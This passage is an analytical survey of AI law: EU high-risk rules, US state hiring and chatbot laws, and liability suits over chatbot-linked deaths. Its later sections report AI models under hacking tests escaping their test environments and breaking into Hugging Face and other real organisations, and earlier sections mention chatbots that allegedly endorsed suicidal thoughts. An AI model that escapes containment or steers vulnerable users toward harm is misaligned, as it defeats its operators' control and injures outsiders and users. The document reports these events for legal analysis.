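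Researchers have a similar worry, since universities and volunteers often release small models without expecting income. New York's frontier act exempts academic research, and the EU's open-source exemption helps many non-commercial projects. AB 2013 has no general research exemption, so a public university that offered Californians a small text generator would apparently have to publish the same summary as OpenAI.

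One argument for asking more of developers is that customers and the public cannot see what data their models were trained on. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summary AB 2013 requires to a list of ingredients. They point out that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a data set behind an early image generator, and that the public knows this only because outsiders could inspect the data. A high-level summary would not have revealed the material, but if it had named the data set, researchers would have known where to look. Whitmer and Rashkovich also mention Mobley v. Workday, a lawsuit over AI hiring tools, and argue that companies using such tools cannot judge their legal exposure without some transparency.

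Disclosure at this level is cheap enough to justify, even for small developers, if the forms stay short. It does little about severe risks, since a developer can describe its data accurately and never check whether the model helps people make weapons. As training becomes more efficient, more models below the frontier threshold will have abilities that first appeared at the frontier. Testing all of them would waste money, but a regulator could require a short check of any model that matches the general ability of earlier models that needed special safeguards. The EU could come close to this by using its power to designate models, while the American states would need new legislation.

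## Rules set by what an AI system is used for

Some rules apply to an AI system because of what it is used for, regardless of the size of its model. From December 2027, the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply to a bank that trains a small model on one laptop to score loan applicants, but not to a chatbot built on one of the world's most capable models, so long as people use it to draft emails. Use-based rules usually divide the duties between the developer, who knows how the system was built, and the deployer, who knows whom it affects.

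### How the EU classes a system as high-risk

The AI Act has two routes into its high-risk category, and neither depends on training compute. The first covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The EU narrowed this route in July 2026 with amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software that only makes a lift more convenient or efficient is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. The amendments also moved industrial machinery from the Act's main regime to its own sector law.

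The second route is a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Within each area, only the named uses count. For example, scoring a person's creditworthiness is on the list, but detecting financial fraud is not.

A system on the list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. The scheduling tool in the hiring example qualifies. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically evaluates personal traits from their data, so the CV-ranking tool does not qualify even if its developer argues that it only prepares the recruiter's decision. A developer that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons and register the system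 in an EU database. The European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but legislators kept it in a simpler form, according to the law firm Cooley.

### What the developer must do

The firm that sells the CV-ranking tool has most of the duties. It must first set up a risk management process that lasts for the product's lifetime. It identifies the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduces them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It then tests the tool against measures and thresholds it chose beforehand. The Act sets no numerical limit on a hiring tool's error rate or on the gap between groups.

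The data must suit the tool's purpose and represent the people it will judge, and the firm must look for biases and correct them. A tool's average accuracy can hide serious bias. Suppose a tool is tested on 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them over 55, and judges 95% of all applicants correctly. If it is right about 8,640 of the 9,000 younger applicants (96%), it is right about only 860 of the older ones (86%), so an older applicant is three and a half times as likely to get a wrong result. To find such gaps, a developer may need sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law normally restricts. The Omnibus lets developers and deployers of any AI system use such data to detect bias, but only where other data would not be enough and under strict safeguards.

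The tool must also record its operation automatically, so that people can later reconstruct what happened, and the developer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The developer must supply instructions that state the tool's accuracy and known limits, and must design the tool so that a person can understand its output, overrule it and stop it. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, because a recruiter who approves every ranking provides no real oversight. Throughout its life, the tool must have a level of accuracy and resistance to errors and attacks that is appropriate to its purpose.

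Before selling the tool, the firm carries out a conformity assessment to check that the tool meets all these requirements. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the firm does this itself. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and regulated products go through the procedure set by their own safety laws. The firm then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark that appears on many European products, and registers the system. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

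Self-assessment keeps costs down for small firms, but it puts a lot of trust in sellers who want to reach the market. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028, whereas an EU hiring tool needs no outside examination before employers start using it. National authorities can demand the documents afterwards. The maximum fine is the higher of 3% of worldwide turnover and €15 million, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized firms. A CV-screening firm with a turnover of €4 million would therefore face a fine of at most €120,000.

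### What the deployer must do

The retailer that buys the tool must follow the instructions and assign competent people with real authority to oversee it. If the retailer controls the input data, it must check that the data is relevant and representative. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, tell applicants that it is using the system, and stop using the system if it appears to pose a serious risk. An employer that uses a high-risk system on its existing staff must tell them and their representatives first.

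Some deployers must also assess how an AI system will affect fundamental rights before first using it. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone using AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A bank therefore has to write down who its credit-scoring system will affect, what could go wrong and how people can complain. A retailer that uses AI to screen job applicants does not have to do this, although rejecting someone for a job can hurt them as much as refusing them a loan.

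A deployer can become a developer without writing any code. Suppose a shop manager pastes 200 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten. The chatbot was not a high-risk system, but the shop has arguably changed its purpose to one on the list of high-risk uses, and anyone who does this takes on the developer's duties. The chatbot's original developer must provide the shop with information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many developers have a reason to put this restriction in their terms. If they do, the shop would need a risk management process and a conformity assessment for a system it cannot inspect, so in practice it would have to stop using the chatbot this way.

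### The new dates

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. Days before the first deadline, the Omnibus moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives practical reasons. The technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. Without the standards, companies would have had to prove that their systems' accuracy was "appropriate" with no agreed way to measure it.

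| EU rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Chatbot disclosure and deepfake labels | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties, listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
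| High-risk duties, regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties, older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The delay may exempt some products for much longer than 16 months. A system that is on the market before its deadline has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, unless it is intended for public authorities. A vendor that launches a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could keep selling that version to private employers indefinitely. Most software changes often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant, and the Act's definitions do not settle that.

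### Rules for every AI system

The EU's AI Act bans some practices outright, regardless of the model or who uses it. Since February 2025, nobody may use AI to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm. The Act also bans social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, predicting crimes from someone's personality or profile alone, and building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately. Developers may not sell systems that infer people's race, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few serious purposes, such as finding an abducted child, and normally with prior authorisation.

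Another ban covers AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets "workplace" to include recruitment. If the CV-screening firm added a video interview feature that rated candidates' enthusiasm from their faces, that feature would be illegal, while the ranking tool would only be high-risk.

Two further bans apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI that creates or alters realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks them by selling a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks them if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and correct misuse. The preamble suggests filtering training data, teaching the model to refuse, and checking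 prompts and outputs. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system to produce such material, so an advertising agency is not liable merely because its image generator has weak filters. Fines for any banned practice can reach 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million.

Disclosure rules also apply regardless of size. A developer must design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of business must say that it is artificial, although an evidently artistic or satirical work needs only a discreet notice. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm COBALT, notes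 that the Commission has published guidelines on these duties and that there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

These rules work best with companies that want to comply. Someone running an open-weight image model at home can remove the mark, and a person acting privately has no duty to label anything. The marks will help a news agency check material from mainstream tools, but a missing mark does not show that a picture is real.

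### Colorado's rewritten law

In the United States, rules on use come mostly from the states, and Colorado's law has changed the most. In 2024, Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first comprehensive state statute on AI, but legislators later postponed its start to 30 June 2026. xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April 2026, the first time it had joined a challenge to a state AI law. Three days later, the court stayed enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the state's attorney general, according to the National Law Review. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the 2024 law before it took effect and starts on 1 January 2027.

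The new law requires much less of companies. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), legislators dropped the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, along with risk management programmes, annual impact assessments and the duty to report problems to the attorney general. The remaining duties mostly concern explanation. Developers must tell deployers a tool's purpose, its limitations and, as far as they know, the kinds of data it was trained on. Deployers must give notice before using the tool. After an unfavourable decision, they have 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. People can then ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have the case reviewed by a trained person with authority to overrule the tool.

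The law covers decisions about jobs, schooling, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, but only if a tool "materially influences" the decision. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* describes a two-part test: the tool's output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law does not cover software that only summarises or organises applications for a human reader.

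Draft rules from 6 October would make this test easier to meet. If a manager sees a score and the decision matches it, the draft presumes that the tool influenced the decision, even if the manager also interviewed every candidate and read every file. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* adds that an employer who hires from a staffing agency's AI-generated shortlist would still be legally responsible. The presumption is sensible, because nobody can observe how much a score influenced a manager. But if recruiters mostly agree with a tool, most of the decisions they make with it would fall under the law.

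Business groups object to the presumption and the timetable. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies need at least 12 months after the final rules appear. The attorney general has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, an offer that does not bind later decisions.

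Enforcement will probably start after the law takes effect. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains that the stay also covers any replacement for the 2024 law. The stay lasts until the court rules on a request for an injunction, which xAI can file up to 28 days after the attorney general completes the rules. If the attorney general completed them on 31 December, xAI could file as late as 28 January, and the judge would then need time to decide.

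Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If each missing explanation counted as a separate violation, an employer that failed to send 500 could face up to $10 million in penalties, compared with the $1 million that California can seek from a frontier developer for one violation. For the first three years, companies get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*.

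### Texas and the state rules on hiring

Texas also considered a broad law on high-risk AI, HB 1709, but then passed a much narrower one. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has applied since 1 January 2026 to anyone who develops or deploys AI in the state. It forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, to infringe constitutional rights, to discriminate unlawfully, or to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. State agencies must tell people when those people are dealing with AI, and may not use AI for social scoring. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation. The penalty for a violation that the company cannot fix is between $80,000 and $200,000.

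Applicants will find it hard to prove intent under the Texas act, which provides that a disparity alone does not prove intent to discriminate, even if a tool rejects older people far more often than younger ones. A careless vendor is therefore fairly safe from liability under this act, though other discrimination laws may still apply. In Illinois, by contrast, the Human Rights Act has since January 2026 barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, promotion or dismissal. Employers there must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI for these decisions, and may not use postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait.

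California regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep the related records for four years. From 1 January 2027, separate California privacy regulations will give people notice of automated decisions about them and, in many cases, a way to opt out. The privacy regulations apply only where the technology replaces human judgement or comes close to it. The retailer would fall outside them if its recruiter understood the ranking, weighed other information and could depart from it, but under Colorado's draft the same recruiter's decision would still be covered whenever it matched the ranking. Unlike these states, New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of many hiring tools.

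An employer recruiting nationally could follow the strictest version of each rule by notifying every applicant, checking for unequal results, explaining each rejection and having a qualified person handle appeals. That would be cheaper than running a different process in each state, but it would extend Colorado's rules to thousands of applicants who have no right to them.

### Companion chatbots

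Several states have passed laws on chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, after reports of teenagers who died by suicide following long conversations with them. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, adds protections for minors, including measures against sexually explicit material. It also lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement does not depend on the attorney general alone.

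Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Operators will have to estimate users' ages, disclose that the user is talking to AI, protect teenagers from simulated emotional dependence, and report to the attorney general each year, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Operators may not present a chatbot's output as equivalent to the services of a licensed professional.

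Which systems these laws cover depends heavily on how they define the product. California's law excludes bots that only provide customer service. Mondaq's *The Statute Was The Threat. The Rule Is The Invoice* argues that Colorado's definition does cover a mortgage company's support bot, since it talks to the public and imitates a human. A strict reading would require the company to write a suicide-response procedure. That seems excessive for a bot that answers questions about interest rates, although a crisis is quite likely to come up among people in serious debt.

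None of the three laws has a compute threshold, so a companion app that runs on a small open-weight model has the same duties as one that runs on a frontier model. This makes sense because users can become emotionally dependent on a model that is not very capable.

### AI in medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had been assessing software for decades before the current wave of AI. Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Higher-risk devices face stricter review. For many AI products, the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. An entirely new high-risk device needs evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials. By mid-2025, the FDA's public list included more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, most of them for reading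 medical images.

AI developers want to keep retraining their models, but under this system a significant change normally requires a new review. In 2022, Congress authorised the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. For example, a company whose software finds tumours on scans could submit a plan to retrain the model on images from new scanners, specifying how it will test each version and what accuracy each must reach. It could then release updates within the plan without returning to the FDA each time.

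The boundary depends on intended use. Some software that advises doctors is not a device if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice and the software does not analyse images. A general chatbot also normally falls outside the definition if its developer does not market it for diagnosis, even though many people ask chatbots about their symptoms. A narrow tumour detector may therefore face months of review while a far more capable model answers medical questions without any review. The EU's high-risk category has a similar gap, since it also depends largely on the purpose the developer specifies.

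### Whether rules on use are enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that most questions about safety cannot be answered by looking at the model alone. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving away a password. The text may be an ordinary, polite request to follow a link, and the harm lies in where the link leads, which a model asked to write the message has no way to determine. They concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email filters and web browsers, where the context is visible.

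Hiring supports the argument for basing rules on how an AI system is used. The developer of a language model cannot certify that it is fair to job applicants, because fairness depends on the vacancy, the pool of candidates and what the employer does with the ranking. The CV-screening firm and the employer can measure these things, and the EU puts the duties for hiring systems on them.

Anderljung and colleagues had already given the main counterargument in their 2023 white paper, which is that sector regulators cannot reach criminals and hostile states. The high-risk regime relies on deployers that regulators can find, that have a budget for compliance and that have something to lose if they break the rules, none of which is true of a ransomware gang. Anderljung and colleagues agreed that harm depends on context, but concluded that developers should assess a model's dangerous abilities before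 anyone gets access.

Supporters of use-based rules can answer that a regulator doesn't need to reach the attacker if it can reach the target or a supplier. Banks must secure their systems no matter who attacks them, and DNA companies can check orders no matter who designed the sequence. The two sides therefore disagree less about who obeys the law than about whether defenders can keep up with attackers. Claude Mythos Preview is evidence that defenders sometimes need help, since no rule on hospitals or banks would have given them the head start that Anthropic's restricted release did. Once cheaper models catch up, defenders will have to rely mainly on the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

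The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with the use-based view. It began in OpenAI's own testing, which involved no customer and no use that a legislator would have thought to list. The AI Act's high-risk duties would not have applied even if they had been in force, because the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Only OpenAI could have prevented the breach, by controlling how it ran the test.

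Rules on models would do just as badly at preventing harm from particular uses of AI, since the state frontier acts do not cover a hiring tool that rejects older applicants. If legislators had to choose one kind of rule, either choice would leave some victims unprotected.

The EU's new bans on sexual images combine the two approaches. Legislators named a harmful result and required developers to build in safeguards against it. This works for child sexual abuse material because it is harmful in any context, so a filter can identify it from the output alone. An answer about how a virus spreads could help a vaccine laboratory or an attacker, so the harm depends on who receives it. A company that hosts the model can check who is asking and what else they have asked for, but a rule on laboratories or hospitals would not require it to.

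## Consumer, liability, privacy and hacking law applied to AI

Most consumer, liability, privacy, discrimination and hacking law predates chatbots. These laws have no compute threshold or list of AI uses, so they apply to AI companies whatever the size of their models. They differ greatly in what a claimant or regulator must prove, and most of all in whether they require proof that a person intended the harm, which is hard to show when a model does something nobody asked for.

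### What each law requires

In a consumer protection case, a regulator usually has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them, but not that the company meant to mislead anyone. US federal law also bans unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer regulator, used the ban on deception against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay paid $193,000 under an order the FTC finalized in 2025. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of these broad bans, so its orders matter mostly because breaking one is expensive.

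Under American product liability law, an injured person must typically show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. The defect can be in the design or the lack of a warning. Claimants often add a negligence claim, which requires proof of carelessness. Courts still disagree about whether software is a product.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and AI systems, and it covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must show a defect, damage (which can include medically recognised psychological harm) and a causal link. Outsiders can rarely inspect an AI system, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant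 shows that a defect is likely, or when the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A violation of the AI Act could therefore help an injured patient win a case against the maker of a diagnostic tool.

The directive would not help an applicant whom a CV-screening tool wrongly rejected. According to its preamble, discrimination and purely financial loss do not by themselves give rise to a claim.

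Privacy regulators in the EU don't need to prove injury. A company must have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and must tell people how it uses the data. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the developer of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because it had no legal basis for using personal data and no adequate age checks. American privacy cases against AI companies have made less progress. One plaintiff accused Perplexity, Meta and Google of disclosing chatbot transcripts to help target advertising, then dropped the case, according to Tech Justice Law's *April 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup & Analysis* (2026). In October 2026, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over how OpenAI acquired children's data.

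American employment law forbids some practices because of their effects, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Suppose a ranking tool passes 20% of younger applicants to a recruiter but only 10% of equally qualified older ones. The older applicants can use that gap as evidence, and the employer then has to justify the practice. In *Mobley v. Workday*, federal judge Rita Lin allowed a nationwide collective action over Workday's hiring tools in May 2025 (Litigation Conferences, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Update*, 2025). Workday sells the software and is not the employer, but Lin had already accepted that it might be liable as the employers' agent. The CV-screening firm in the hiring example could face the same argument. *Mobley* is still pending. In 2023 an employer, the online tutoring company iTutorGroup, paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software automatically rejected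 older applicants.

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, is the least suited to AI. Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Victims with large enough losses can also sue, as Amazon did in November 2025 over a Perplexity shopping agent that acted inside customers' Amazon accounts. People had deliberately sent that agent to Amazon, but intent is much harder to show when a model enters a system that nobody told it to enter.

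### Chatbots and the deaths of users

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in early 2024 after forming a deep attachment to chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Garcia alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards and did not respond adequately when Setzer began expressing thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had hired them.

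Character.AI argued that strict product liability did not apply because a chatbot is software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. It also argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the case on either ground. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why words that a language model strings together are speech, Futurism reported. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

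The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not find anyone liable. In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle it and four other cases from New York, Colorado and Texas on undisclosed terms. The settlement ended the case before any appeals court could decide whether Conway was right, so other judges can still disagree.

Victims' families and survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role. OpenAI has replied that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The second argument is more convincing when a chatbot gives a fact anyone could look up than when it holds a long conversation that adapts to one user's state of mind.

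In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI so that one judge can handle their common questions. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about harming themselves. Five of the eight cases in the original request for coordination concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

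Four of those complaints rely on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. If a defendant breaks a law meant to protect people like the victim, a court can presume that the defendant was negligent. But the families would again have to prove intent. Because a chatbot is not a person who can commit a crime, they would have to connect its replies to a deliberate decision by somebody at OpenAI. The claim that the product's design was unsafe looks stronger because it doesn't require proof of intent.

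A design claim must still establish causation. Courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link to anyone else's earlier conduct. In the case of Adam Raine, who died at 16, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). His parents allege that it also gave him information about methods. A product can sometimes give the right advice and still have an unsafe design, and a chatbot can worsen an existing illness. A jury would have to weigh OpenAI's two points against the full transcripts.

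Recent litigation over social media may help the families. On 9 June 2026, a California judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube for harming a young user. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that the judge distinguished harm caused by a platform's design from harm caused by what people posted there. The distinction matters because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects platforms from liability for other people's posts. A chatbot company is probably in a weaker position than Meta because its own model writes the replies. But Meta expects to win on appeal, and a win could weaken the design argument in other cases too.

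Courts can sometimes act before a trial. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, fearing that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked and give his chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation.

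State governments have followed private claimants in suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on 14 October, each in their own state's courts. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the alleged harms, which include encouraging suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. Under consumer law, the states can argue that a safety claim was misleading without proving that it led to a particular death, which avoids some of the causation problem. They are seeking penalties, damages, profits and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*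 (2026).

Setzer and Raine died before any of the frontier duties took effect, but the American duties would not cover similar deaths now either. As in the earlier example of fatal medical advice, a single death is not a catastrophic risk, and the developer would have to report it only after a loss of control. A chatbot that agrees too readily with a distressed teenager is arguably working as designed. A report under the EU's code of practice would come too late for the victim. Several states have passed companion-chatbot laws that address the danger much more directly.

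### The 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get information that would help with their task. They took roughly 17,000 actions in under two days, according to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff realised their models had got out only when Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July.

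The disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, and it found that its models had hacked three outside organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Two of the organisations had not noticed. Anthropic said that Irregular, a contractor that helped with the tests, had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. Meta described a similar error, again involving Irregular, in which a model told to attack a fictitious company entered the systems of a real one with the same name. Google made a comparable disclosure in September.

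A court could distinguish between the cases because OpenAI's models got past a barrier that the company had built, whereas Anthropic's and Meta's could reach the internet because people had made a mistake. In every case, though, the model was carrying out the hacking task it had been given, and the developer failed to keep the test away from real targets.

### Which rules the break-ins engaged

California's SB 53 was the only state frontier act in force at the time. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the only type of reportable incident that might apply is a model deceiving its developer. But a model can get out of a test environment without deceiving anyone, and OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had nothing to report. Anthropic's and Meta's models did not need to bypass any controls to reach the internet. Some of the models may also have been below the act's compute threshold, as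 most of Anthropic's 2026 models are.

California could still ask whether OpenAI followed its published framework, which must cover the risks of using models internally. The state's attorney general has opened an inquiry, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). It is unclear whether the inquiry involves the act.

In the EU, much depends on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before release, which does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that they were testing models in the laboratory and that the contact with real companies was accidental. The European Commission could give at least two answers. First, the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that arise from development, and this duty would mean little if the exemption covered all development. Second, a company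 that was already selling a model in the EU when the test took place could not easily describe the test as pre-release work. The first answer seems more important, because a model can cause harm before it is released.

The Commission has not yet opened a formal case. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, including whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Commission had sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission gained its power to fine these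 developers on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, so the companies may also dispute whether a fine can cover what happened in July.

The hacking statute raises the problem of intent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would be liable for the break-in. The law does not treat an AI agent the same way, according to AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has ruled that an AI agent cannot violate hacking law but that the person behind it might, according to the summary in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026).

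Some lawyers see a way round this in a part of the CFAA that covers recklessly causing damage. Mondaq's article suggests that a company could face liability if it deliberately disabled a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to the outside world. But that provision still requires the access itself to be intentional, and OpenAI did not intend its models to enter Hugging Face. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has suggested that the bureau will concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes (Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026)). By mid-October, prosecutors had charged nobody. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would extend the CFAA to the operators of AI agents.

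A civil claim for negligence looks more promising, because the victim would need to show only that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares the developers to someone who keeps a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked. Tiger owners are generally liable for an attack even if they took reasonable care, and some people want the same strict liability for AI agents that escape. Under ordinary negligence, OpenAI could argue that nothing like this had happened before, but developers can no longer argue that. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in July that the company would not take legal action for the time being, so a court is unlikely to rule on the negligence question soon.

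The FTC may get further. Its spokesperson confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). A person familiar with the inquiry said that the agency had taken early steps before July and would look at unfair and deceptive practices, and probably at harm from rogue systems (The Indian Express, *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*). The agency would not have to show that anyone intended a break-in, but it would have to show harm to consumers. That could be difficult when the immediate victims were companies, although the FTC has used the same power against firms that protected customers' data badly. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has said that AI agents are tools and that companies should be liable for the harm their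 products cause.

### Do frontier rules neglect present harms?

Critics of frontier regulation say it focuses on hypothetical disasters while AI is already harming people. In 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues made this argument in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wanted regulators to focus on what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and spreading synthetic media.

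The chatbot cases support part of the criticism. Teenagers died, the frontier acts that legislators then passed would not have covered their deaths, and the families had to rely on older law. But legislators in New York and California also passed companion-chatbot laws at about the time they were working on frontier acts. Omitting a harm from a frontier act is a serious fault only if legislators treat the act as a substitute for other laws. A better criticism is that lawsuits usually start only after somebody has been hurt.

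The break-ins fit the criticism less well because they were both a present harm and a frontier one. They came from the most capable models, during tests that the developers ran partly to understand severe risks, and they immediately affected real companies. The frontier rules also covered them poorly, since California's reporting duty probably did not apply and the EU's may not have. This suggests that the state acts are too narrow even for the dangers they were meant to address.

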